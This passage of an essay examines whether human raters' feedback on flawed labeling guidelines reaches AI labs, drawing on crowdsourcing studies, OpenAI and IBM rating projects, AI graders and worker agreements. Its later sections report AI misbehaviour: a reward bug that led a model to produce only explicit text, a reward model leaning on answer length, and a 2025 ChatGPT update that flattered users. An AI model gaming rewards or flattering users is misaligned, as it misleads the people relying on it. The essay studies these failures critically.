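Workers' examples also fit the request more often when they could see what earlier workers had found (93%, compared with 60% when they searched alone). Each group produced only 15 examples, so the difference is uncertain, but it is some evidence against rules like Outlier's that stop raters from comparing notes.

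"Accuracy" here means agreement with what the client wanted. In one version of the task, the client wanted wolves and foxes counted as dogs, and the tags raised accuracy from 70.1% to 91.0%. If a lab explained its lisinopril rule this well, raters would reward overconfident doses more reliably than before.

### A comment box without replies

In *WingIt*, Manam and Quinn (2018) tested how much accuracy suffers when workers, like Google's raters, get no reply to their comments. They planted 65 ambiguities in 34 web-search tasks. For example, one task asked for the release date of "Harry Potter" without saying which film. The study had 304 workers, and Manam and Quinn acted as the client themselves.

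Workers who couldn't ask questions got 39% of answers right. Accuracy was only slightly higher when workers could post a question with their best guess at the answer (41%) or rewrite the instructions (40%), then carry on without waiting for the client. It rose to 63% and 64%, respectively, when the client also promised a response within three minutes. Workers who expected a response also raised more points, 2.7 on average compared with 1.9.

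Without a client to check them, workers' guesses went straight into the instructions for everyone else. Manam and Quinn think the good guesses helped later workers about as much as the bad ones misled them. This supports the vendors' worry that raters who settle doubts among themselves may get them wrong. The remedy in the experiment was a client who answered. Median time per task rose from 136 to 173 seconds, and for a rater on $15 an hour, the extra 37 seconds cost only about 15 cents.

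A lab with thousands of raters can't answer every question in three minutes. In *Sprout*, Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2018) built a tool that groups workers' comments so that a client can deal with many at once. Three workers looked at each of 300 pictures (is this a car?) and 300 websites (is this about travel?). They suggested a rule for any item they found ambiguous, and answered the rest with an explanation. When workers all called an item clear but gave conflicting answers, the tool treated the item as ambiguous, whereas many quality filters would have marked a worker wrong.

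Eleven students then spent 18 minutes on each task, improving one set of instructions with Sprout and the other with a tool that let them sort the items but showed no comments. Most preferred Sprout. Two experts scored the instructions out of five without knowing which tool had produced them. For cars, the instructions written with Sprout averaged 4.0 from one expert and 3.2 from the other, compared with 2.8 and 2.0 for those written with the other tool. With so few students, chance could explain those gaps (p = 0.11), and the experts found no difference for travel. Bragg and his co-authors didn't measure whether the better-rated instructions produced better labels.

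For the more recent *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (2025), researchers revised a guideline over three rounds, partly by adding worked examples. Agreement among the people who helped develop it rose from 0.31 to 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Among annotators who had no part in writing it, agreement rose from 0.32 to 0.48. The new guideline therefore seems to have helped people who had only read it, though those annotators may also have improved with practice.

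Researchers seldom ask workers for comments, or at least seldom report doing so. *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing* (2023) reviewed about 170 articles that described a trial run with crowdworkers. Fourteen reported using the trial to improve the instructions, and ten reported asking for open-ended feedback. Workers will often give feedback if asked. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), which describes a toolkit with an optional comment box, cites evidence that people fill in such boxes without extra pay. According to earlier research cited in *In Search of Ambiguity*, making the box compulsory is a mistake because many workers then type something useless to get past it.

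### What a ten-cent task leaves out

Manam and Quinn paid workers 10 cents for a correct guess about what the client wanted and 5 cents for a wrong one, and promised to approve the work of anyone who followed their own best guess. In the inequality for when a rater reports, this puts the chance of punishment near zero and replaces the burden of writing with a small profit. The rater with the lisinopril pair writes her report unpaid and may lose eight weeks' income. WingIt gives a good idea of what a lab could gain once raters speak up, but it doesn't show how many would do so unpaid and at risk of losing income.

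The clients in these experiments also wanted to hear from workers. There was no vendor between them with a contract to protect, and no manager had to admit to a mistake. None of the experiments deliberately included a rule that was clear but wrong, and telling a client that its rule could hurt someone is much harder than asking which Harry Potter film it means.

### OpenAI's chat room

OpenAI's early papers describe work closer to real rating. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), its researchers trained models on human judgments of short texts, including summaries. They found that raters and researchers had different ideas of a good summary. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried to close that gap by staying in much closer contact with their raters.

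The researchers hired raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two vendors, Scale and Lionbridge, but dealt with the raters directly, which shows that a lab can do both. Raters could ask questions and debate hard cases with one another in a shared chat room. The researchers also held office hours and occasionally had video calls with individual raters to discuss disagreements. The rating website had a space where raters could raise concerns about a question. Before the main group started scoring summaries on separate qualities such as accuracy, a few raters did a trial to catch anything confusing. The researchers also added answers to an initial group's common questions to the instructions.

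Raters ended up agreeing with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The margins of error overlap, so the two rates are about the same. Stiennon and colleagues credit the whole procedure, which also included paid training, regular feedback and firing the weakest performers, and the chat room's separate effect is unknown.

When the researchers talked cases over among themselves, their agreement rose to about 95%, so much of the disagreement disappeared once people could explain themselves. They also found that leaving out the raters who agreed with them least didn't make the reward model more accurate. This is one project on one kind of task, but it suggests that a lab may gain less than it expects from removing raters who disagree.

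OpenAI kept the chat room for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to a passage quoted in *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues chose about 40 contractors with a screening test (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should have come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These large gains came from human feedback, but they aren't evidence that the chat room helped, because OpenAI trained no comparison model with raters it didn't talk to.

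Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model learned the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves. In 2020 OpenAI had likewise defined a good summary by its researchers' own judgment. In Coyne's terms, these raters were extending the designers' judgment, and the chat room helped them do it more faithfully. Raters could also have used the chat room to object to a rule, but neither paper describes a rule that changed because a rater objected.

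### Direct contact compared with a vendor

A chat room is enough for forty raters, but NVIDIA's 6,400 would need a staff to answer them, and labs now usually leave that work to vendors. Rosenthal and colleagues at IBM could compare direct contact with contact through a vendor because they used both at once, with seven raters in direct contact and forty communicating through a vendor's representative.

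The seven in-house workers did better work than the vendor group. Reviewers accepted 87% of their conversations and 69% of the vendor group's, even though the vendor's own checkers had already thrown out 309 of the first 800. The in-house conversations were also longer, with an average of 7.6 turns against 4.2, and drew on more than twice as many different passages.

Direct contact is only one possible reason for the 18-point gap. IBM paid its own raters by the hour, while the vendor's raters earned money only for accepted conversations, which rewards speed. In-house raters typically spent at least an hour on each conversation, while the vendor's raters spent 30 to 45 minutes. The in-house raters were also more experienced, and they did the reviewing, so they were partly judging their own team's work. The gap therefore probably overstates the effect of direct contact.

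The guidelines provide better evidence. Seven in-house raters could contact the researchers directly, but the forty people in the vendor group could not. Early on, many faults in the vendor group's conversations were ones the in-house raters had already raised, such as confusion over how to find varied passages. IBM used those remarks to rewrite the guidelines and tutorial videos for everyone, so the in-house raters' feedback could fix problems for the vendor group too.

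A lab could copy this without renegotiating any vendor contracts, but it would still miss anything that only the outside raters know. For example, if none of the seven has worked in a hospital, they may all think the lisinopril rule is fine.

### AI graders

Labs increasingly use AI models to grade answers. For OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical answers released in May 2025, 262 physicians wrote the grading criteria, and a model checks each answer against them. In the dose case, a physician might write that a good answer must mention kidney function, and the model would then mark Response 2 down every time.

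That is an improvement on asking someone with no medical training to choose in three minutes. Rule writers who know the subject write fewer bad rules, which leaves raters with less to report. An AI grader also doesn't get tired or depend on the job to pay rent. A lab can prompt it to flag any rule that seems to reward a dangerous answer, and current models can draw on far more information about drugs than most raters can.

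Researchers already use models this way to test the wording of instructions. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) is about refining guidelines in a loop with AI annotators instead of people. Such a loop might catch vague sentences before human raters see them.

A grader trained on ratings made under the confident-answer rule may fail to flag the problem with Response 2. Using the same model for every item also removes the disagreement that might have revealed the rule. With five human raters, the former nurse's −3 enters the data, even if a filter later deletes it, whereas five copies of one model may all give a 2.

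AI graders therefore make rater feedback less important for vague rules and ordinary mistakes. But when a rule is clear and wrong, they can remove a check on it, unless the lab asks a differently trained model to criticize the rule or keeps some people involved. Those people also matter more than raters used to. A physician who writes one bad criterion affects every answer the model grades with it, so she needs someone to tell if she has second thoughts.

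IBM's experience is a reason to keep human reviewers too. Its researchers had a model write whole conversations, and reviewers accepted 72% of them, a slightly higher share than they accepted from the vendor's raters. But the model's conversations drew on a much narrower range of passages, and people were needed to identify the conversations that weren't good enough.

### Agreements and standards

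Outside pressure has led to several promises to raters. Most of these promises make it safer for raters to speak up, but they don't give anyone at the lab a reason to listen.

Fairwork's dealings with Sama are the best-documented case. Tighanimine and colleagues report that Sama at first met none of Fairwork's thresholds for fair work. It then made 24 policy changes and scored 5 out of 10 in 2023, but fell to 3 in the 2024–25 follow-up. One of the changes was a commitment to make one-year contracts the default, or to match contracts to the length of a project where possible. If Sama keeps that commitment, it could help a labeler who keeps quiet because her contract ends next month. The lower score and Fairwork's failure to confirm several of the commitments are reasons to doubt that it will.

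Fairwork judges pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A vendor could do well on all five and still have no way to tell a client that its labeling rule is wrong.

Accenture's Google Help workers got a union contract in 2024. American union contracts usually let a worker challenge a dismissal before an outside arbitrator, which makes complaining less risky. They rarely cover the quality of the instructions workers are given, but a union representative could still take a complaint about a guideline to management without naming the person who made it.

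DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, worked with Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and advocacy groups, on rules for DeepMind's research teams, published in 2022. Teams have to pay at least a local living wage, run a pilot before a project starts, and set up clear, regular communication with workers. The last two requirements give workers a way to comment on a guideline, and a pilot lets them do it at the best time, before thousands of ratings depend on that guideline.

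DeepMind hasn't published figures on how many remarks raters send through this route or how many guidelines change as a result. Its rules may not have covered the raters on Bard, which was a Google product.

### Does silence make models worse?

WingIt and *In Search of Ambiguity* both show that labels improve when clients respond to what workers find unclear. The effect on a finished model is harder to establish.

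Raters watched a model go wrong in OpenAI's 2019 project, when a coding mistake reversed the reward and the model learned to write whatever they scored lowest. OpenAI had told them to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon produced nothing else. The raters kept scoring its output while the researchers slept, and the researchers noticed the problem only when training had finished. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* suggests that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, could have prevented this.

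The raters had seen the fault for hours but couldn't stop it. However, the cause was a bug, not a guideline, and the researchers lost a training run but caught the bug before anyone used the model.

Other experiments change the labels and measure the effect on the trained model. For *RLTHF* (2025), researchers trained a reward model on human comparisons, then reversed every label that contradicted its scores, about 25% in a set of chatbot conversations and 20% in a set of summaries. They trained one model on the original labels and another on the altered ones. Against the same opponent, the altered labels raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% for conversations and from 59.4% to 60.2% for summaries.

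So labels do affect the finished model, but changing a quarter of them moved the result by less than five points. A reward model, not a rater, made these corrections. It was trained on labels from the same raters it was correcting, and it may have changed a correct label to match the majority. Under the lisinopril rule, this method would probably reverse the former nurse's vote.

Models can also tolerate a lot of random error. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers swapped labels at random and measured the gap between a reward model's scores for the better and worse answers. They had to corrupt about 16% of the labels to halve that gap in one model and 33% in another. Accuracy at picking the preferred answer didn't track the shrinking gap, so a lab that checked only accuracy could have missed it. The reward model also relied more on an answer's length as they swapped more labels.

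This is reassuring about careless or hurried raters, but much less so about a bad guideline, because its errors don't average out. We can reasonably infer from how training works that such a guideline harms the finished model, but no published experiment seems to follow a rater's ignored remark through to a released model.

Labs can reasonably reply that they don't depend on raters to find every mistake. A pharmacist can audit a hundred answers in a day, automated tests can check thousands of drug doses before release, and users complain when something goes wrong. Suppose audits, tests and user reports each catch half of all bad guidelines, independently of one another. Only 12.5% would survive all three. If raters then caught a third of those, the figure would fall to about 8%, a useful reduction but hardly enough to make a dangerous model safe.

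The weakest assumption in that calculation is independence. A lab that believes users want confident answers may write tests that reward confidence and tell its auditors to look for it. Users aren't much help in catching dosing errors, since a man who feels dizzy from taking too much lisinopril may never suspect the chatbot.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT even though some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. The update made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with almost anything, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company later explained that its automated evaluations had looked good and that users in a trial had liked the new version, but it called the release the wrong decision.

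Both sides can cite this case. Consistent with the labs' reply, ordinary checks caught the fault quickly, but only after the update had reached the public. The testers had noticed something beforehand, and OpenAI heard them but gave more weight to its numbers than to their unease. A contracted rater's comment about lisinopril would have to be weighed against the same kind of numbers.
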